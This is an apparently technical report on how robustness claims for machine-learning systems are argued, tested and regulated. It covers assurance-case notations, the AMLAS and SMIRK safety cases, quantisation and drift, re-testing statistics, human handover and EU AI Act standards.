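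Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence uses nodes for claims, arguments and evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation, the equivalent nodes are called goals, strategies and solutions, and separate symbols show context, assumptions and justifications. In either notation, a reviewer can start at the top and check at each link whether the lower nodes, if true, would establish the upper one.

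### Five kinds of step

Claims-Arguments-Evidence has five standard building blocks for these links:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. "The classifier copes with fog and rotation" becomes three claims, about fog, about rotation and about both together. Without the third, the parts would not add up to the whole.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A developer who tests the classifier on a desktop computer must show that the car's computer gives the same labels.
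- Evidence incorporation attaches a piece of evidence to a claim that it supports directly. A test report can support "the classifier misread one of these 5,000 images", provided the labels are correct.
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "Robust to fog" becomes "fails on at most 1 in 1,000 images in fog up to density D". The reviewer has to ask whether the precise claim still covers what the vague one promised.
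- Calculation works out one value from others. In the earlier four-cell example, the shares of use and the failure probabilities gave a total of 3.17 failures in 1,000.

Each step needs its own justification, such as a reason to believe the parts are complete or the two computers are equivalent. Most of the argument in Dong and colleagues' templates for their Reliability Assessment Model concerns whether the assessor carried out the model's four steps rigorously.

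### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing the network. The method has six stages, and each ends with a template in Goal Structuring Notation that the developer fills in.

In the first stage, the developer sets the scope by working out which of the whole system's safety requirements the network must help to meet. The template assumes that these requirements are correct, because the argument for them belongs in the system's safety case.

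In the second stage, the developer turns them into measurable requirements for the network. These must always include robustness, which Hawkins and colleagues define as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them. One of their examples requires a network to identify a person in any pose. They also note that errors differ in severity, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70. The template includes one claim that the network meets its requirements and another that the requirements are the right ones. The developer supports the second claim with expert review or simulation. The case needs both claims because a network could meet every listed requirement even if the list left out a relevant condition, such as fog.

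In the third stage, which covers data, the developer specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then checks the images against this specification. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues combine each sign with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The developer has to find the combinations with no images and explain why the gaps are acceptable. A separate team should collect the images for the final verification by looking for realistic ways to make the network fail, and keep these images hidden from the developers.

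In the fourth stage, the developers train the network, record their decisions and test it on their own test data. They can repeat this test after every change, so a good result is only preliminary evidence of robustness.

Most of the evidence from tests and proofs enters the case in the fifth stage. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers verify each requirement, and their log must describe how they kept the verification data from leaking. If they use a proof, they must also justify how they translated the requirement into a mathematical property. Hawkins and colleagues warn that users can learn little about robustness to rain from a proof for pixel changes below 0.06.

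The last stage is deployment. The developer tests the network inside the system, predicts what mistakes it will make and argues that the system can detect and handle them.

The guidance's fifth template includes a claim that the test platform is similar enough to the one in use, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the argument for it. A developer making a claim about a classifier "as installed on the car's computer" would have to write that part from scratch.

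### SMIRK, a complete case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case, so outsiders can check the argument against the results.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the part of the image containing the object and rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor. The car brakes only if the object passes this check and a simple test of physical plausibility.

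Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They allow far more misses than false detections, because the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract needless braking. The limit of 93% in the first row below comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS, although they say they validated it for SMIRK. The results are for 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

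| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

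SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least 10 images per second, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

The robustness requirements have no limits of their own. Within 50 m, SMIRK must work in all situations in its domain and identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. The domain is narrow: a country road on a clear day, with clean sensors and at most one pedestrian. The case therefore contains no evidence about fog or rain. To check robustness within the domain, Borg and colleagues divided the images into slices and compared the results. Their counts give these shares of missed pedestrians:

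| Slice | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Man | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Almost all the missed children were more than 80 m away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness at the edge of the image as a known problem.

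On its own, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false detections. The developers had chosen its confidence cut-off to meet the limit on their own data, but it classified new shapes, such as pyramids, as pedestrians. The anomaly detector solved this problem by removing 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 m. But it also rejected real pedestrians in 2,762 images, all within 50 m.

The man accounts for 2,546 of these images. He is a construction worker, and nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which may be why the anomaly detector flagged him as unfamiliar. The verification data contains only three people, and each went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 m should show him. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of the images of him. This is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three people is well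 below it. If the limit applies to each person, SMIRK is not robust to appearance.

In the safety case, a rejection by the anomaly detector counts as harmless because the driver stays in control. That is reasonable for a traffic cone, but if the detector rejects a construction worker, the car doesn't brake automatically. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show.

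Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. It braked immediately in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is only to brake. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones, the car correctly did not brake.

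Borg and colleagues say the 25 scenarios cover every pair of conditions. This can't be right, because six kinds of pedestrian and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In the published list, the running woman is the only person who moves straight towards the car.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements and that they had shown how to provide sufficient evidence of safety for such a limited domain. But the case needed 34 separate items of evidence and documentation, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their conclusion also depends on which limit applies to the sequences of five images. Under the preprint's requirements, 99% of sequences must pass, but its results use a limit of 3% for failures. SMIRK failed on 2.3% of sequences, so it met only the second limit.

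### An argument for the sign classifier

Suppose the developer of the invented sign classifier tests it on 5,000 images and it misreads one. The top claim is that version 1.0 fails on at most 1 in 1,000 images from the stated distribution, at 95% confidence. The context is the domain and the intended use from the earlier robustness claim. Five claims support the top claim:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
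|---|---|
| The list of perturbations covers the conditions that matter in daylight | Hazard analysis; misreadings recorded on test drives |
| The test images are independent draws from the stated distribution, and none of their signs appear in the training data | Collection records; a search for near-duplicates |
| The failure rate is at most 0.95 in 1,000, at 95% confidence | The result for each image; the calculation |
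| A limit of 1 in 1,000 is strict enough for the display, and the team set it before the test | Derivation from the tolerable rate of wrong displays; a dated protocol |
| The classifier gives the same labels on the car's computer as in the test | A comparison of both on the same images |

A reviewer might object that the list leaves out glare from a low sun. This objection defeats the claim that the list covers the conditions that matter. The test result is still correct for the images tested, but it no longer supports a claim about daylight. Suppose glare affects 2% of daylight images and the classifier misreads 10% of those. Glare alone would then cause 2 failures per 1,000 daylight images, twice the limit. Adding the word "glare" to the list would not answer the objection, but the developer could either repeat the test on 5,000 new images from a distribution that includes glare, or exclude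 glare from the domain and show that the car can recognise it and blank the display.

Another reviewer finds that 1,000 of the test images show signs that also appear in the training data. This defeats the claim about independent images, so the calculated failure rate is no longer supported. If the one misread image is among the other 4,000, the upper bound rises to about 1.2 in 1,000, and the classifier no longer passes. The developer can replace the 1,000 images with new ones from other roads and check that there is still at most one failure in 5,000. To prevent such leaks, the developer could assign every sign to either training or testing before taking any photographs. Borg and colleagues similarly used different simulated people for training and verification.

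A third objection is that the developer originally planned a limit of 0.5 in 1,000 and relaxed it after seeing the result. The calculated bound of 0.95 in 1,000 still holds, because it doesn't depend on the limit. The objection defeats the claim that the limit is strict enough and that the team set it in advance. A dated protocol would show when the team set the limit. If the developer changed it, someone who hasn't seen the results should derive it again from the tolerable rate of wrong displays. If that also gives 1 in 1,000, the classifier can pass, but the case should mention the change. For SMIRK, the project's public version history might show whether the limit of 1% or 3% came first.

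### Do assurance cases persuade more than they test?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was already safe.

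A complete set of documents can also seem more conclusive than it is. *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, AI Sweden's data page for SMIRK, says that the safety argument and its 34 items are "proof" that the network achieved its safety goals. Borg and colleagues claim only that the evidence is sufficient, and their own counts for the construction worker cast doubt on that claim.

Defenders of assurance cases accept the risk of bias and propose several remedies, including independent review. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification tests. Reviewers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements and the data specification, first separately and then together. Borg and colleagues used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. In a simple version of this method, if one reviewer finds 20 faults,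 another finds 15, and 10 of the faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. But the estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both reviewers overlook the same kind of fault, the estimate will be too low.

Another remedy is to record the objections in the case, with the evidence that answers them. A reviewer of the sign classifier could then see the objection about glare and judge whether the new test dealt with it. Recording objections gives the developer a reason to look for weaknesses, but only if someone has the authority to keep an unanswered objection in the case and delay approval.

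Some engineers also estimate their confidence in each claim and combine the estimates. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five supporting claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This figure is different from the 95% confidence in the top claim, which accounts only for chance in the choice of test images. The calculation is useful because it shows how small doubts add up, but its inputs are personal judgements. A reviewer who had never thought of glare could be 95% sure that the list of perturbations was complete.

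SMIRK partly supports both sides. Borg and colleagues did not report that SMIRK missed the construction worker more often than the limit allows, even after inspections, independent tests and the journal's peer review. But an outsider can work this out from the published counts, and could not have done so from the averages alone.

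## When does a robustness claim have to be assessed again?

An assurance case describes a system at one moment. The case for the invented sign classifier covers version 1.0 of the network, running on one type of computer, with images from one stated distribution. If the developer retrains the network, moves it to a cheaper chip or starts selling the car in a foggier country, the old evidence no longer covers the product as it is used. The claim may still be true, but it lapses until someone repeats the relevant tests.

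A claim may also no longer hold under a new use, even if the measurements are still valid. If the manufacturer starts using the same readings to set the car's speed, the team needs a new hazard analysis, a stricter threshold and probably a larger test.

### Duties from inception to retirement

In the draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC set requirements (marked "shall") and recommendations (marked "should") for each stage of a system's life. The draft may still change before publication.

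| Stage | What the organisation does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Documents the robustness objectives, metrics and thresholds (a threshold can wait until development) | shall |
| Design and development | Describes the data; sets a threshold for each newly found risk | shall |
| Verification and validation | Checks each part of the domain against its threshold | shall |
| Deployment | Checks whether a change of arithmetic or software breaks a threshold | should |
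| Operation | Regularly collects data representative of use and re-tests against the same thresholds | shall |
| Continuous learning | Tests the updated network on both new and old data, and records the results | shall |
| Re-evaluation | Repeats the original verification and the later checks; documents how the network and the domain have changed | shall |
| Retirement | Makes a final assessment, which can help the designers of a successor | should |

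The last assessment takes little work if the earlier records exist. Suppose they show that the sign classifier failed more often every winter, when the sun was low. The developer of the next version would then know to include low sun in the domain from the start.

The weak wording for deployment is harder to justify because changing how a computer stores a network can affect its robustness much more than its ordinary accuracy.

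### Fewer bits per weight

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit weights. To fit it on a small computer they often quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, quantised an image classifier called DeiT-small to 4 bits without retraining it. Its file shrank from 84 to 26 megabytes. They then compared its accuracy on unaltered photographs and on strongly corrupted ones:

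| Weights | Unaltered | Contrast change | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.85% | 39.46% | 33.18% | 30.36% | 32.82% |
| 4-bit | 78.94% | 33.84% | 28.88% | 26.30% | 28.92% |
| Loss in points | 0.91 | 5.62 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 3.90 |

A tester who used only unaltered photographs would have missed most of the damage. With 3-bit weights, the difference was even larger. The network kept 73.61% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but its average accuracy over the four corruptions was 12.05%, compared with about 34% at 32 bits.

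Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose these worst cases to illustrate a problem they propose to fix, so the typical loss is probably smaller. A second network, ResNet-50, lost only 0.15 points under impulse noise. But its file shrank by only 7%, so most of its weights were probably still at full precision, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of quantisation.

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, found more mixed results. They applied 15 combinations of compression techniques to three networks and measured the errors under 15 kinds of corruption, on a scale where 100 means as many errors as the uncompressed network. Quantisation to 8 bits alone raised the average to 105.5 on one dataset and 109.0 on another. Yet 69% of the compressed networks did no worse than the originals. On the first dataset,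 ResNet-50's score ranged from 76.7 to 201.7, depending on the technique.

The improvements may have come from extra training rather than compression. Techniques such as pruning, which removes weights, involved further training, which may have made the networks better in general. Average accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.2% to 88.2% with pruning alone.

A developer who tests a network at two precisions cannot assume that it is robust at the precisions between them. For example, a network could pass at 4 and 16 bits but fail at 8. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, who found that robustness against attacks does not consistently rise or fall with the number of bits.

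A different order of operations can matter even when the precision is the same, and under ISO/IEC's draft, assessors are to consider it. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that were built to detect the order and precision of a computer's operations and that misled every verifier tested.

For the sign classifier, the developer could run the quantised version on the car's computer with the original 5,000 test images. The new version passes if all the labels are the same as before, because there is still only one failure, but it fails if it misreads one more image. The developer can reuse the images as long as they weren't used to choose how to quantise the network. A developer who tried ten settings on them and kept the one with the fewest failures would need new images.

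### Decay in an unchanged network

A network can also get worse in use although nobody has touched it. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds of change in the data:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the car meets more fog.
- In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, for example because cities replace many 50 signs with 30 signs.
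- In concept drift, the same input needs a different answer. A new law might turn signs of a certain design from limits into recommendations. A re-test with the old labels would not reveal this.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none stayed at its validation performance. The study excluded any system whose developers had retrained it or changed its decision thresholds. It compared performance in the original validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards, then repeated the comparison with the first period set to three months and to nine.

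Calibration often drifted before discrimination did. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases it gives a 90% probability turn out to be positive. Discrimination is its ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. If the car displayed a limit only when the sign classifier was at least 90% confident, and all the classifier's confidence values drifted upwards, their ranking would stay the same but more wrong readings would reach the display.

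Kopanitsa also found that the decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. In a car, the equivalent might be a software update that makes the camera drop frames. The evidence comes from only one organisation and cannot establish causes. The systems are also anonymous, and some may not be neural networks.

Broader figures suggest that decay is common. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and co-authors found decay in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this does not mean 91% of pathology tools will get worse.

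Models lose accuracy at very different rates. In *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026), a neural network whose predictions were checked against field measurements was most accurate in its first six hours. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) re-tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator, using six-month periods, each starting a month after the last. The model met its preset targets for up to two periods. In the second period, the share of its warnings that were correct fell sharply, and the indicators of change in its inputs did not explain the drop.

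Kopanitsa's results support watching the inputs for early warnings, since this requires no labels. The mobile operator's case shows why developers still need to re-test on labelled data.

### How often, and with what rule?

ISO/IEC's draft requires the frequency of re-tests to follow from the risk assessment. One useful figure is the number of extra mistakes that could occur before the next re-test. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 20,000 signs a year, and the classifier's failure rate rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000 just after a re-test. With yearly re-tests, the cars would misread 400,000 more signs before anyone found out. Monthly re-tests would reduce that number to about 33,000.

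Frequent re-tests create a statistical problem that the draft does not discuss. A classifier can fail a re-test by chance even when its true failure rate is well below the limit, so a failed re-test is weak evidence that anything has changed. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2 in 1,000, a fifth of the limit, and the developer repeats the original test each month with 5,000 new images, allowing at most one failure. The classifier has about a 74% chance of passing each test, but only about a 2.5% chance of passing all 12 in a year.

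*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds in advance. For the sign classifier, two failures in 5,000 could trigger a warning, because the result would no longer support the claim. Ten or more could trigger a stop, because a classifier exactly at the limit would fail that often only about 3% of the time. Results between the thresholds don't show whether the classifier is within the limit. Pooling a year's 60,000 images would help, since the test could then allow more than 40 failures and this classifier would average 12. But a pooled result could hide a decline in the last two months. If a missed decline could cause a crash, the developer should suspend the system at the warning.

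Between re-tests, the developer can track a signal that needs no labels, such as disagreements with the digital map. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions several medical monitoring projects that use cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is this week's count and *k* is slightly above the usual count. Suppose the classifier and the map usually disagree on 10 of every 10,000 readings, *k* is 12 and the alarm sounds at 15. Weekly counts of 11, 15, 17, 16 and 17 give totals of 0, 3, 8, 12 and 17. The alarm sounds in the fifth week, although no single count is extreme. Someone then has to check whether the classifier or the map has become worse.

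*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the cause of a problem before retraining and, after any change to the model, repeating every test from before deployment. This applies to small repairs too, because a patched network is a new version. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues propose sending robots patches as small as 6 kilobytes. Their repair recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost under the contrast change, so a developer could not assume that it restores the original robustness.

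### Networks that keep learning

Some networks continue to adjust their weights in use. A network that learns from new data can get worse on old data, which is why the draft requires tests on both. Holzinger and Colletti arrange such tests in a matrix,

*M*ᵢⱼ = performance on data from period *j* after training on all data up to period *i*.

A version of the sign classifier that keeps learning might have these invented failure rates per 1,000 images:

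| Training data | Images from 2025 | Images from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2025 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Up to 2026 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The update brings the classifier within the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the new images but takes it over the limit on the old ones. If 80% of future images resemble those from 2026, the overall rate is 0.84 in 1,000, which is within the limit, so a single average would hide the failure on the old images. The old conditions may return, for instance if 2026 had a mild winter.

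Holzinger and Colletti applied their matrix to product reviews, summaries of research papers and 37,921 school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The networks with the highest accuracy in the training period tended to degrade fastest, because they relied on details that changed over time. Networks that reused general features from earlier training on other data degraded more slowly. A developer who chooses the network that is most accurate at the start may therefore have to replace it sooner.

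Comparing each update only with the previous version is risky because small changes can add up. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a network that outlines the spinal cord in scans. Its developers accept a new version if its measurements stay within a set range of those from the last stable version. This catches sudden jumps but can miss gradual change. If each update of the sign classifier were allowed to raise the failure rate by 10%, a rate of 0.8 in 1,000 could exceed the original threshold after three updates. Each update should therefore meet that threshold as well.

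### Handing over to a person

A system can also be robust through organisational means, by detecting an unfamiliar input and handing over to a person. For example, the car blanks its display in thick fog and leaves the driver to read the sign. ISO/IEC's draft covers tests of the detector but does not explain how to assess the handover.

Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar. The detector flags 95 of these and misses 5. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 familiar images. The share of false alarms is

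198 / (198 + 95) ≈ 68%,

so about two thirds of the alarms are false. If 10% of the images were unfamiliar, the same detector's alarms would be false only 16% of the time. An assessor who tests it on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images would get 2%, which says nothing about what drivers will experience.

The 95% figure also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers used. The draft describes detection as flagging inputs that are "completely out" of the usual distribution. A photograph of a cow is easy to flag, but fog slightly thicker than density D is harder to detect and more likely on the road. Testers should report the detection rate separately for each kind of input.

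For the handover, the assessor needs to measure how often and how quickly the person responds correctly. If drivers fail to respond to 10% of the correct alarms, the system mishandles 14.5% of unfamiliar images, made up of the 5% the detector misses and the 9.5% it detects but drivers don't respond to. Raising the detection rate to 99% would reduce the total to 10.9%, while halving the drivers' failures would reduce it to about 9.8%, so here it would be better to improve the alarm than the detector.

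False alarms can make drivers respond worse. If drivers got so used to false alarms that they ignored 40% of all alarms, the system would mishandle 43% of unfamiliar images, even with the same detector. A short trial might not reveal this, because people lose trust in an alarm gradually.

The handover can also fail because the driver has too little time. The car reads signs from up to 30 metres away, and at 50 km/h it covers that distance in about 2.2 seconds. A driver who takes three seconds to look up after the display goes blank will already have passed the sign.

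## What do laws and regulators accept as evidence of robustness?

In the European Union, some of this testing will soon be a legal duty. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, which could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, set out in Article 15. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

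A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could discourage companies from making major design improvements to older systems.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a provider (usually the company that puts the system on the market) to ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

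For robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which can include backups and fail-safe plans. The requirement therefore applies to the whole system, not just the network. If the invented sign classifier were part of a high-risk system, blanking its display in thick fog could count as such a measure.

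Adversarial examples come under the cybersecurity part of Article 15, along with attacks on the training data. A malicious sticker and a patch of fog therefore fall under different paragraphs, and DIN SPEC 92001-2 makes a similar distinction. The routes to compliance may also differ. A system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them, but this would not show that the system is robust to conditions such as fog.

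Article 15 does not specify what level is "appropriate". The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms either, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. The provider has to supply nearly all of the eight parts of a testable claim, including the domain, perturbations, threshold and confidence.

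The phrases "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible" can also set different requirements. A sign classifier that misreads few enough signs without the cheap lens heater from the earlier example has an appropriate level of robustness, but it is arguably not as resilient as possible. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would also require one spare camera after another, because the paragraph sets no limit on cost. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding which measures are appropriate, with stricter controls for greater risks. Until courts or standards settle the question, a provider would be wise to record which improvements it rejected and why.

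### How a standard can stand in for the law

A provider can avoid part of this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each standard will map its clauses to the law, so a provider can see which requirements it must still show it meets in another way.

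The Commission has cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act so far, EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns the provider's quality management system. A company could follow the standard fully and still have to show separately that its product copes with conditions such as fog.

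Standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. They belong to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, is writing. The committee first combined the two subjects in Part 2, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. The committee has since divided the material:

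| Part | Subject | Position in the available listings |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft submitted to CEN members in May 2026 |
| EN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | Draft available |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | New project from 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project from 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The entry for robustness is the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, which gives the same start date for accuracy. The committee can presumably reuse material from its earlier draft, but it had less than 16 months from that date until the first legal deadline. The renumbering has already caused confusion. One DIN entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency. A contract that refers to prEN 18229-2 as the robustness standard may therefore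 bind the supplier to the wrong document.

A separate CEN/CENELEC draft, *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. Its listed publication date is 12 January 2027, so guidance on attacks may arrive well before guidance on natural conditions such as bad weather.

### Will the robustness standard contain numbers?

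Part 5 probably won't contain many failure limits. Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector, and Part 5 will presumably do the same for robustness. It would be hard to justify using the same failure limit for a program that sorts job applications and one that finds tumours.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido and colleagues write that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. They expect standards to set the criteria for choosing metrics and the conditions for tests, while providers choose the metrics themselves. For accuracy, they write that a standard should ensure that the provider's thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate". These are their own views, and the standards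 committee could still decide otherwise.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series could supply some of the methods, but it does not give a presumption of conformity by itself. CEN adopted the first part as a technical report in December 2023, and according to the JRC brief, documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* project would adopt the second part, on formal methods, as a European standard, but it is listed as being at an early stage. DIN's register lists the third part, on statistical methods, as an international project.

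Adopting the series unchanged would leave another gap. Soler Garrido and colleagues note that international AI standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation using the system, whereas the AI Act protects the people it affects. A company might accept a robustness test result because the remaining errors cost it less than fixing them would. But if the system screens job applicants, much of the harm from those errors falls on the people wrongly rejected, so a threshold based on the company's losses would be too lenient.

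In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Who judges the evidence?

For most of the listed uses, the provider judges its own evidence, with no outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* calls this procedure internal control and applies it to every listed use, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, except biometrics, such as face recognition. If the provider of a biometric system has fully applied harmonised standards, it can choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. It must use a notified body if it has not fully applied the standards, or if none exist and the Commission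 has issued no specifications of its own.

Without a standard, a face recognition company has to pay for an outside assessment, while a recruitment software company can still assess itself. However, the recruitment software company has no official test to follow and no presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority later challenges the result.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. If the sign classifier fell under this rule, its developer could describe monthly updates on new images and set limits on the changes in performance. An update that took the failure rate outside those limits would not be exempt. A plan that only promised to keep improving the network would be too vague, because any change would fit it.

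### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

How the EU AI Act applies to AI in a product depends on which of the Act's two lists contains the sector's law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the full high-risk requirements apply directly to products in the first list, such as medical devices and toys. The second list includes cars, civil aviation and railways, for which the EU relies on each sector's own legislation to introduce corresponding requirements. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery from the first list to the second.

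| Sector | How the requirements reach it | Who assesses the product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly | A notified body under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | New machinery rules must "reflect" them | As machinery law provides | By 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation | New aviation rules must take them "into account" | As aviation law provides | "In due course" |
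| Cars | Vehicle rules will include corresponding requirements | As vehicle law provides | "In due course" |

A medical device maker must satisfy Article 15 and medical device law in one assessment, and can use one quality management system for both. The assessment also depends on which measures the maker reports. Suppose a network screens photographs of the retina, refuses to grade 200 of 1,000 because the lighting is poor, and is right about 97% of the rest. The maker could declare an accuracy of 97%, although only 776 of the 1,000 patients got a correct answer. Refusing may be a sensible fail-safe, but a notified body would need both the refusal rate and the accuracy, measured under the lighting found in ordinary clinics.

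There may also be a shortage of assessors. According to the recitals of the amending law, bodies that already assess products under sector laws can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products for 18 months after the law took effect. The National Law Review gives the effective date as 27 July 2026, so this period ends on 27 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for medical devices begin. After that, a body needs a designation under the AI Act to continue.

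The amendments affect seven articles of the EU's main civil aviation law. When the Commission adopts new rules under those articles for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account. This gives it more discretion than it has for machinery, where the new rules must ensure that the requirements are reflected. Neither provision sets a failure rate. An applicant might bring something like Pai's runway-sign detector to an aviation authority, which would have to judge both the target for missed signs and the assumption that errors in successive images are independent.

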